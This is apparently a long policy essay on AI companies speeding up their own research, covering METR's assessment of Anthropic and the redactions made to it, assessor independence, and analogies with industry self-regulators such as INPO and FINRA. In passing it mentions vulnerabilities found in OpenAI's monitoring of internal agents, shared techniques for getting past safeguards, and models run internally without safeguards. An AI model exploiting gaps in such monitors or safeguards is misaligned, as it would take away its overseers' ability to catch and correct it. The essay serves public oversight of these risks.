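Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That judgement is based partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It gave several reasons why its estimate might be too high, among them that Anthropic had an unusually slow spell before late 2025. Anthropic's models have also come close to solving many of the benchmarks, so their scores increasingly depend on the few hard tasks that remain. And progress may be slower on messy work that nobody can grade automatically.

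### Why it is hard to credit AI

METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that did the same year's research without AI, so it could only rule out other causes one at a time. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. But Anthropic had also been hiring, and one researcher told METR that this was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Both could be right, since new staff add more when they use AI, and benchmark scores can't separate the effect of hiring from the effect of AI.

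METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight.

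The two uncertainties compound. If Anthropic is going twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the gain, the company would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. With the same share, AI added only about a quarter of the old pace if the overall figure is 1.3, and 1.6 times the old pace if it is 3. Outsiders have still based forecasts on the central guess. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Partly because of that number, all the forecasters in the group came to expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. The forecasters stated their assumptions, but neither they nor their readers could examine the evidence for the 80% figure.

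METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for policy, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks.

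### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. Readers can therefore dispute the method behind the 1.9 figure, but they have almost no explanation of the 80% figure to assess.

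METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text, and to say whether any finding depended heavily on it. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR explains that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. Granting this right is a small concession for a company, but it helps readers a great deal. Without it, they might have mistaken the benchmark analysis for the whole case and judged the case weaker than it was.

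Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended them on those grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is strongest for the bottlenecks, because a list of what is and isn't holding back the leading company would help a rival decide where to invest. It is weaker for a summary figure such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which shows a rival what is possible but not how to achieve it.

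A few weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason is that companies learn about each other's safety practices mostly from public documents. Publishing also lets outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, join the debate about standards, and it helps readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works for METR, but this last reason puts a heavier burden on METR than on anyone else.

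The first argument is harder to apply to acceleration. If a rival copies a company's published methods for monitoring its agents, everyone is safer, but if it copies what made the company's research faster, the problem gets worse. Full publication is therefore a good default for evidence about safeguards and a poor one for much of the evidence about speed, though someone outside the company still needs to see that evidence.

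### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November, the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete text of METR's safety report or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic refused on 4 December, giving one reason for all the redactions, the same one it had given METR. White also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called the redactions a trade-off that it was still assessing.

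Byrne cited those concessions in the reply asking for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that if Anthropic accepts that the findings are serious, a committee responsible for scrutinising AI needs the evidence behind them. Byrne added that refusing because of what rivals might learn reinforced the worry that companies put competition ahead of public safety. In early December, before the deadline, the committee still did not have the text.

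Byrne has the stronger argument on principle, because a committee of MPs is not a rival developer. But Anthropic has a better case about leaks than its letter made. MPs cannot be sued for what they reveal in the House, so a promise of confidentiality depends on their willingness to keep it. In December 2018 another Commons committee published about 250 pages of Facebook's internal documents that a Californian court had sealed. It had obtained them by ordering an American businessman visiting London to hand them over.

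The committee would also struggle to judge material that left even METR and Anthropic's own researchers unsure. It might do better to ask for a few specialists from the AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, to read the full text on the company's premises, with no copy leaving the building, and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. Trusting a public body instead of a charity that the company had invited in would be a modest gain, but the committee would get a second opinion on the 80% figure.

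The US Congress is better placed, because a company in San Francisco that defied a congressional subpoena would risk prosecution for contempt, whereas one that declined a letter from London would risk bad publicity. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic invited METR to assess it, though it could have chosen a less critical organisation or none at all. METR does not seem to have softened its findings in return. It wrote that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and it thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and leading presentation, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that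 the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the company. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. An organisation that exists to examine AI developers has a lot to lose if they refuse access, and its staff have the skills those developers pay most for. Ending the dependence on companies for access would take a law that gives assessors access whether or not the company likes them. A rule that assessors wait a year or two before joining a company they have examined would help reduce the influence of possible job offers.

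Assessors become more dependent on a company when it also pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded them. An agency with strict standards could lose business to a competitor, and no one in the arrangement earned more by finding a problem. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also had poor models and too little data, so fees were not the only cause.

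Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which the researchers persuaded the regulator to try a different system on a random half of the factories in the study. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. A suspicious number of readings under the old system fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was really over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the change in how auditors were paid.

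In an AI version, developers would pay a levy, and a public body would choose the assessor and set the fee. Assigning assessors at random would be harder, because only a handful of organisations could do the work. It would be easier to have a second team repeat part of the assessment, using the same benchmark scores but making its own choices about method. The regulator would then learn how much the answer depended on who did the calculations.

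### What the assessor may see and say

METR worked with Anthropic under at least three sets of terms during the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered how Anthropic's models might misbehave in such settings, relied only on the company's internal report. The acceleration assessment drew on much more. In October, the company began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, under terms set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, who can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

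| Terms | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but removed nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with a right for Anthropic to refuse requests | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
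| Employee-like access, from October | Internal tools and systems, with company hardware and desks | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

Anthropic changed nothing of substance in the review it had the most power over, but cut heavily from the assessment it had less power over. The sensitivity of the subject seems to affect what the public gets to read more than the contract does. Negotiating away a company's veto is worthwhile, but it would not have let Parliament see the bottleneck analysis.

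Who sets the questions may matter more than who can redact the findings. A redaction leaves a visible gap, but when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, there was no finding to redact. Readers know it was dropped only because METR chose to report it. It was also one of the few questions whose answer an auditor could verify from records. Once an assessment has begun, the company should not be able to narrow it without the agreement of whoever commissioned it.

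Employee-level access should make assessors harder to steer, because they can search a company's systems without knowing in advance which documents to request. It also carries a risk seen at Boeing, whose representatives usually took their concerns to colleagues. METR's staff differ in an important way because they answer to METR. But six people with Anthropic desks and laptops will come to know the researchers they are judging, so it would be sensible to rotate them.

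An assessor could also write two versions of a report, a public one that leaves out trade secrets and a full one for a named official. The company would propose redactions to the public version, and someone with no stake in the outcome would settle disputes, much as a judge can read a document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it. The official would have to face real penalties for disclosing the full version. This arrangement would almost completely answer Anthropic's stated objection, since rivals would see no more than they do now.

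METR's findings did not require anyone to act. Anthropic amended its prospectus five days after the assessment appeared, but it did so under securities law. An assessor with no right to return also has to rely on the company's word that it has fixed a problem. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, as Bot Mutiny reports.

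A law could require a response to an assessor's finding, but an automatic limit on research would be a mistake while the measurements are this rough. If research had to stop whenever an assessor's estimate passed 2, a company with an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would have a strong reason to dispute the method, and the assessor would know that a small choice could cost the company billions. A high estimate could instead trigger steps that do little harm if the estimate is wrong, such as a confidential briefing for the regulator, a second assessment by another team, and a written answer from the company within a month.

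### The auditors promised to the White House

The White House accord of September will extend outside assessment beyond Anthropic. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. This is better than relying on individual companies to invite assessors in. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the commitment is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor can look for another.

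The deadlines are also in the wrong order, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing the people who might check those controls. Auditors check a company's practices against a standard. Without one, each company can agree the scope of its audit with its own auditor, so six clean reports in 2027 might each cover different things. Cotra raised a similar problem in September, arguing that most of what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should spend their time producing new evidence.

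Anthropic describes the pledge as allowing either "auditors or evaluators", and the choice will determine whether officials learn anything about acceleration. Auditors of internal controls check whether a company follows its procedures. A company could pass such an audit while its research went three times as fast, just as Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process when they certified the 737 MAX. METR, by contrast, was investigating an open question. A promise to hire an auditor doesn't require the company to have that question investigated, or the auditor to report the answer to the government.

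The assessors' independence will be hard to judge from a list of names. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy that helps clients adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when Claude sells. The six companies could easily disclose such ties, and the White House could ask them to do so before the end of the month.

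Cost is not a serious obstacle to doing this properly. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time. Doing the same twice a year at all six companies would occupy roughly seven people full time, fewer than many banks employ to check their own risk models. It would be harder to find seven people who have the right skills and don't want to work for a developer, and they would still need the companies' permission to do the assessments.

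## Self-regulatory organizations as a bridge

METR saw inside Anthropic because the company gave it access. A self-regulatory organization would make that kind of access a condition of membership. Such a body is run and funded by an industry, and it writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency's oversight.

Companies may tell a self-regulatory organization things they would hide from others. A company can be fined for admitting a weakness to a regulator or sued if it admits the weakness in public, but it can get useful advice by telling engineers from other companies in confidence. Those engineers know what good practice looks like, so they are harder to mislead than a generalist official. If a member ignores them, the regulator can use legal powers that the organization lacks.

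This could connect the companies' knowledge to the government's authority. It could also just move the evidence to a slightly larger circle of insiders.

### Finance, electricity and nuclear power

AI companies usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, dates from the 1930s. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the industry to do most of the policing while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) likens today's AI industry to 1930s finance because it is largely unregulated and people fear it could do widespread harm.

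Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. It can demand records and testimony without going to court, and can bar people who refuse. The SEC approves its rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties.

The electricity industry's body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), had no comparable powers for almost 40 years. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States, and compliance with its standards was voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout left about 50 million people without power, and investigators found that companies had violated several of those standards. Congress made compliance compulsory in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

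NERC still works slowly. Cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas in 2011. Investigators recommended better preparation, but the industry settled for voluntary guidelines. In February 2021 a worse storm caused days of blackouts, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to it. NERC's first binding standard on preparing power plants for the cold took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the first warning.

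The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has the least formal authority of the three bodies but the best reputation.

| | FINRA | INPO | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 3,000 brokerage firms, nearly all by legal obligation | Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant, formally by choice | Its rules bind over 1,000 companies that own, run or use the main power grid, members or not |
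| Funding | Members' fees, plus fines | Members' dues | Charges that electricity customers ultimately pay |
| Inspection powers | Regular examinations; can demand records and testimony | Team visits about every two years, with wide access to the plant and its staff | Audits and investigations, mostly through regional bodies |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | A poor rating that fellow chief executives and the insurer see; loss of membership | Fines and orders to fix problems |
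| Public backing | The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the same plants separately | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves its standards and reviews its penalties |

### INPO after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake before recovering. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

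A presidential commission recommended tougher federal regulation but also urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO before the end of the year and chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, to lead it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who spend around two weeks watching operators work, interviewing staff and comparing what they find with INPO's written standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It also collects reports of failures and near misses from every plant and warns the others what to check, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

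The public does not see the ratings, but the industry's chief executives do. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book and the fullest study of INPO, describes the annual meeting where they learn how every plant scored. An executive whose plant scored badly has to sit among people who know that an accident there could close their own plants. Many executives had left nuclear operations to specialists, so the meeting also made them pay attention to information their own companies already had.

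Insurance adds a financial penalty. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry this kind of insurance, so a company that lost its membership might struggle to keep its plant open.

Peer pressure can still fail. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem well before the shutdown, but the board acted only after the government closed the plant.

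The NRC could tolerate INPO's secrecy because it had its own evidence. It stations inspectors permanently at every plant, and its staff can read INPO's evaluations there. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold incident reports that INPO gave it voluntarily, because INPO did not normally publish them. The ruling protected candour, but it meant the public had to trust both bodies.

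### Why nuclear operators policed one another

Rees's book is called *Hostages of Each Other* because, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against all of them. A well-run utility could not protect itself by being careful at its own plant, so it had a selfish reason to care how the worst plant was run.

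An invented example shows how much this depends on the circumstances. Suppose there are five operators, and an accident at any of them would cost each one 20 because the government would shut down the whole industry. A programme of mutual inspection costs each operator 1 a year and reduces the chance of an accident from 10% a year to 2%. This saves each operator an expected 1.6 a year (8% of 20), for a net gain of 0.6.

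Each operator would gain even more by leaving the safety work to the other four. If one dropped out and the reduction in risk shrank by a fifth, that operator would lose 0.32 a year in safety but save 1 in costs. It will therefore leave unless doing so costs it more than 0.68 a year in some other way. For a nuclear operator, losing its insurance would cost far more than that.

Now suppose the operators compete, and each wins customers worth 10 whenever a rival has an accident. Four in five accidents happen at a rival, so the average accident costs an operator only 12. Inspection now saves each operator 0.96 a year, slightly less than the 1 it costs, so none of them wants it. The threat of government regulation can change this. If operators had to either inspect one another or face regulation that cost each of them 3 a year, they would choose to pay 1 for inspection. But they would then be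 paying to look well run, and the agency would need a way to check whether they actually were well run.

In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies. They did not compete for customers, so an engineer from one could walk around another's plant without learning anything that would hurt the owner's business.

### How much safer INPO made the industry

The average American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the industry's output rose from under 60% of capacity to almost 90%. No American plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

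INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody knows how much, because every operator joined at the start and there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules and put more inspectors into plants after the accident. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. In the 1990s and 2000s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made every hour of running time more valuable, and specialist companies bought up plants and ran them better. The spread of lessons between plants is the part most likely to be INPO's work, because no other body had the reports and the trust to do it so thoroughly.

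INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### Two failures of self-regulation

The NASD had legal powers that INPO lacks, and it still let its most powerful members cheat their customers. Dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD ran, could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers hardly ever used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose $250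 to the gap instead of $125.

After an investigation, the SEC reported in August 1996 that dealers had followed an unwritten convention on prices and harassed firms that broke it. The NASD had seen signs of this for years without acting adequately. Large dealers had too much influence over its committees, and it had been more eager to discipline the small firms that took business from those dealers. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, give the public more seats on its boards, and separate its regulators from the people who ran the market.

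The government's power to step in when self-regulation fails did eventually work, but only after two academics found the pattern in public price data. No comparable public record shows how fast an AI company's research is moving.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had hardly any enforcement. The industry's American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. During its first decade, the programme did not require outside audits, and the association expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

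*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for the size and type of each plant. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that companies with poor records joined for the reputation, knowing that no one would punish them if they failed to change.

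In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants in Responsible Care released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside it. But in a companion paper, they estimated that the programme cut accidents by 69%. This fits Rees's argument, since members seem to have worked hardest on the problems that could hurt them all. An explosion at one chemical plant makes the whole industry look dangerous, while a gradual rise in one plant's emissions rarely does.

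These cases suggest that self-regulation works when members share a reputation, would lose something valuable if expelled, and believe the government will act if they don't. INPO met all three conditions. Responsible Care had a shared reputation, at least for accidents, but no threat of expulsion. The NASD could expel firms, but the dealers who profited from the price convention had a lot of influence over how it used that power.

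### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The AI industry already has a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which leading companies set up in 2023. In June 2026, its director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Representatives of the members sit on the board that oversees the Forum, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum funds research, writes guidance on good practice and runs a confidential channel for sharing information, but it does not lobby.

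All the members signed an agreement on that channel in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, and model autonomy. A model that could do AI research without people might well count as one of them. But the categories do not include the speed of a member's research, and sharing is voluntary.

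The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of techniques for getting past safeguards, and improved safety protocols among the things members have exchanged through the channel. These exchanges are useful and resemble INPO's warnings about equipment failures. But the Forum has announced no inspections or ratings like INPO's, and no penalty for members that withhold information. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

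The Hugging Face incident showed why INPO's work after serious events also matters. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI's voluntary investigation produced some concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation. After a serious event at a nuclear plant, INPO tells every other operator what to look for and checks on its next visit whether they have done so, but no one has that job in AI.

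### Proposals for an AI regulator run by industry

Some proposals would let several private bodies compete to regulate AI companies. In 2025 a Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. The bill did not pass that year. It was similar to regulatory markets, an idea the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield helped develop. In these markets, the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and companies choose which one to hire. The licence has to be easy to lose, or companies will choose whichever regulator asks the least of them.

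Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay by policy writer Dean Ball, applies a similar idea to automated AI research. Ball doubts that officials could write good technical standards today, but he thinks the public should not have to take companies' word for what they do. Private experts under federal oversight would check whether a developer keeps its published safety commitments, and could also report to the government on what automated research means for the economy and national security. No new law would be needed if insurers refused to cover developers that failed the check.

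Ball compares this to financial auditing, which is roughly estimated to cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue. At that rate, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford the annual cost of less than $50 million. Ball also warns that the industry might capture the verifiers, that the cost might keep out new companies, and that verification could become box-ticking. Ball discloses a small stake in a company that works on AI insurance, and so has some financial interest in the idea.

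The insurance link would be weaker than INPO's because nuclear operators must carry insurance by law, while an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could go without it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body modeled on FINRA. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would test the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

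The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped write. An independent AI regulator would have reported to the SEC, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. The plan followed complaints from Silicon Valley that the government's recent steps to slow the release of new models had been too arbitrary. This was a few weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models offline. Much like the utilities after Three Mile Island, the companies were seeking a regulator they could predict and influence.

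The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in late July that industry and government might soon agree, but they did not. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to a report by The Information cited in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

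Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not settled what it could do to a member that broke the rules (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They also haven't decided whether it should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre.

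The new authority, as currently planned, would do little about research acceleration. Its pre-release tests, like the government's voluntary framework, would miss internal models, and its incident reports would miss research that speeds up without anything going wrong. Certifying auditors could help more, but only if the standard requires them to measure how fast research is going. The founders could add that requirement before the launch.

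### Few members and racing rivals

A body with three main members would struggle to discipline any of them. FINRA can expel a brokerage and still have thousands of members left. If the new authority expelled Google, it might lose a third of its funding and much of its claim to speak for the industry. The expelled company could carry on as before, since no law would require it to belong. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks had the same weakness. One solution is to make membership a condition of something developers need, such as large government contracts.

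AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After the Hugging Face incident, officials and reporters asked questions about the whole industry. But the companies compete fiercely, and a scandal at one can send customers to another, as in the last version of the invented example. A nuclear operator gained nothing from its neighbour's carelessness. Acceleration makes the rivalry worse, because a developer that cuts corners to speed up its research may take the lead, and its rivals will then worry more about catching up than about the industry's reputation.

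INPO's method also depends on sending engineers from one company into another. No developer would let a competitor's researchers study how it trains its models, because what they learned could be worth billions, so the inspectors would have to be the authority's own permanent staff. The authority's working group has discussed Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a possible scientific adviser, which suggests its founders see the value of people from outside the companies.

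Chief executives could still compare their companies without giving away secrets. The staff could rate how well each company supervises its research agents, how much of the agents' work people check, and how quickly managers hear of problems. All the chief executives would see these ratings, but only the staff and a government agency would see how fast each company's research is moving. A poor rating would embarrass a company without helping its rivals speed up their research.

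### Antitrust law

Meserole asked Congress in June for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under export controls and antitrust (competition) law. Exchanging warnings about hacking techniques is fairly safe legally, but a joint slowdown is much riskier, which is partly why Amodei wanted government support for coordination between companies.

Government supervision offers some protection from antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving the dealer a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed the dealer to sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. Later decisions gave exchanges more protection where the SEC did supervise them. By going ahead without the government, the AI companies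 have therefore given up what could have been their best legal defence for any joint limit on speed.

Companies can also use standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which was threatening their sales. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious interest in saying so, but the standards body's founders would decide which models count as frontier models, and smaller companies have good reason to want a vote on that.

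Public backing creates a legal problem, because the Constitution limits how far a private body can exercise government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on this basis that FINRA could probably not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether an AI version of FINRA could survive such a challenge. The safest design would probably let the industry's body investigate and recommend, and leave it to a public agency to order a halt to research.

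### Developers who do not join

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are unlikely to face the new authority's first assessments. Chinese developers have even less reason to take part. If members agreed to slow down, these companies could catch up, and members would soon want to leave. A rule requiring members to supervise their agents properly would last longer, because it slows companies less and protects them from their own accidents.

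Nuclear power shows that this kind of cooperation is possible even between hostile countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges confidential reviews like INPO's. Unlike AI companies, however, Soviet and American plants were not competing to build the same product first. Fukushima's operator was also a member, and membership did not prevent the 2011 disaster there.

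### What would reach the government

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but draws on financial crises to argue that they cannot replace public oversight. An industry body can delay public oversight, because a reluctant legislator can point to the companies' own efforts as a reason not to act.

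For research acceleration, the most important question is what the body would have to pass on to the government. INPO kept its ratings from the public, but the NRC had inspectors in every plant. No government has inspectors inside an AI company, so if the body kept its members' figures to itself, officials would know little more than they do now. But companies would probably be less frank if everything they shared went straight to a regulator. A reasonable compromise would keep routine admissions of mistakes confidential but give a government agency the right to read the research-speed figures and to be told at once when a member refuses an inspection.

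Congress could later write that right into law, as it did with NERC's electricity standards, though only after a blackout affected 50 million people. It would then have a trained staff and several years of consistent measurements to build on.

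## Evidence that does not pass through company management

An industry body would still learn about its members' research mainly from their managers. Governments can also test a company's models themselves, send their own staff to its offices and data centres, or hear from its employees. Managers can obstruct all of these, but some kinds of obstruction are easier to notice than others.

### What government testers can examine

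The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology and how well they can act alone. The tests include simplified AI research tasks. Companies sometimes give the British institute more access than a customer would get. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute ran OpenAI's models with their hacking safeguards switched off, against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models broke in, which a customer would have struggled to discover with the safeguards on.

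Tests like these can measure how good a model is at research tasks without relying on the developer's word, but they can't measure how fast the developer's research is going. That also depends on how many copies of the model the developer runs, what staff use them for and how many experiments its chips can support.

Testers also miss what a company does with a model before handing it over. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they put on public versions. So published safety tests may not reflect how a company has used a model. Chan and Manning were mostly discussing hacking, but research poses a similar problem. A model running as thousands of parallel copies, with the company's own code and tools, may achieve much more than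 it does on a standard set of tasks.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also tests models under voluntary agreements, although the export controls of June 2026 gave American developers a strong reason to cooperate with the federal government.

A developer can close this channel by declining a request, and outsiders may eventually hear about the refusal. It can also hand over the model only days before launch, leave out the tools its own researchers use, or never release the model.

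### The letter to the prime minister

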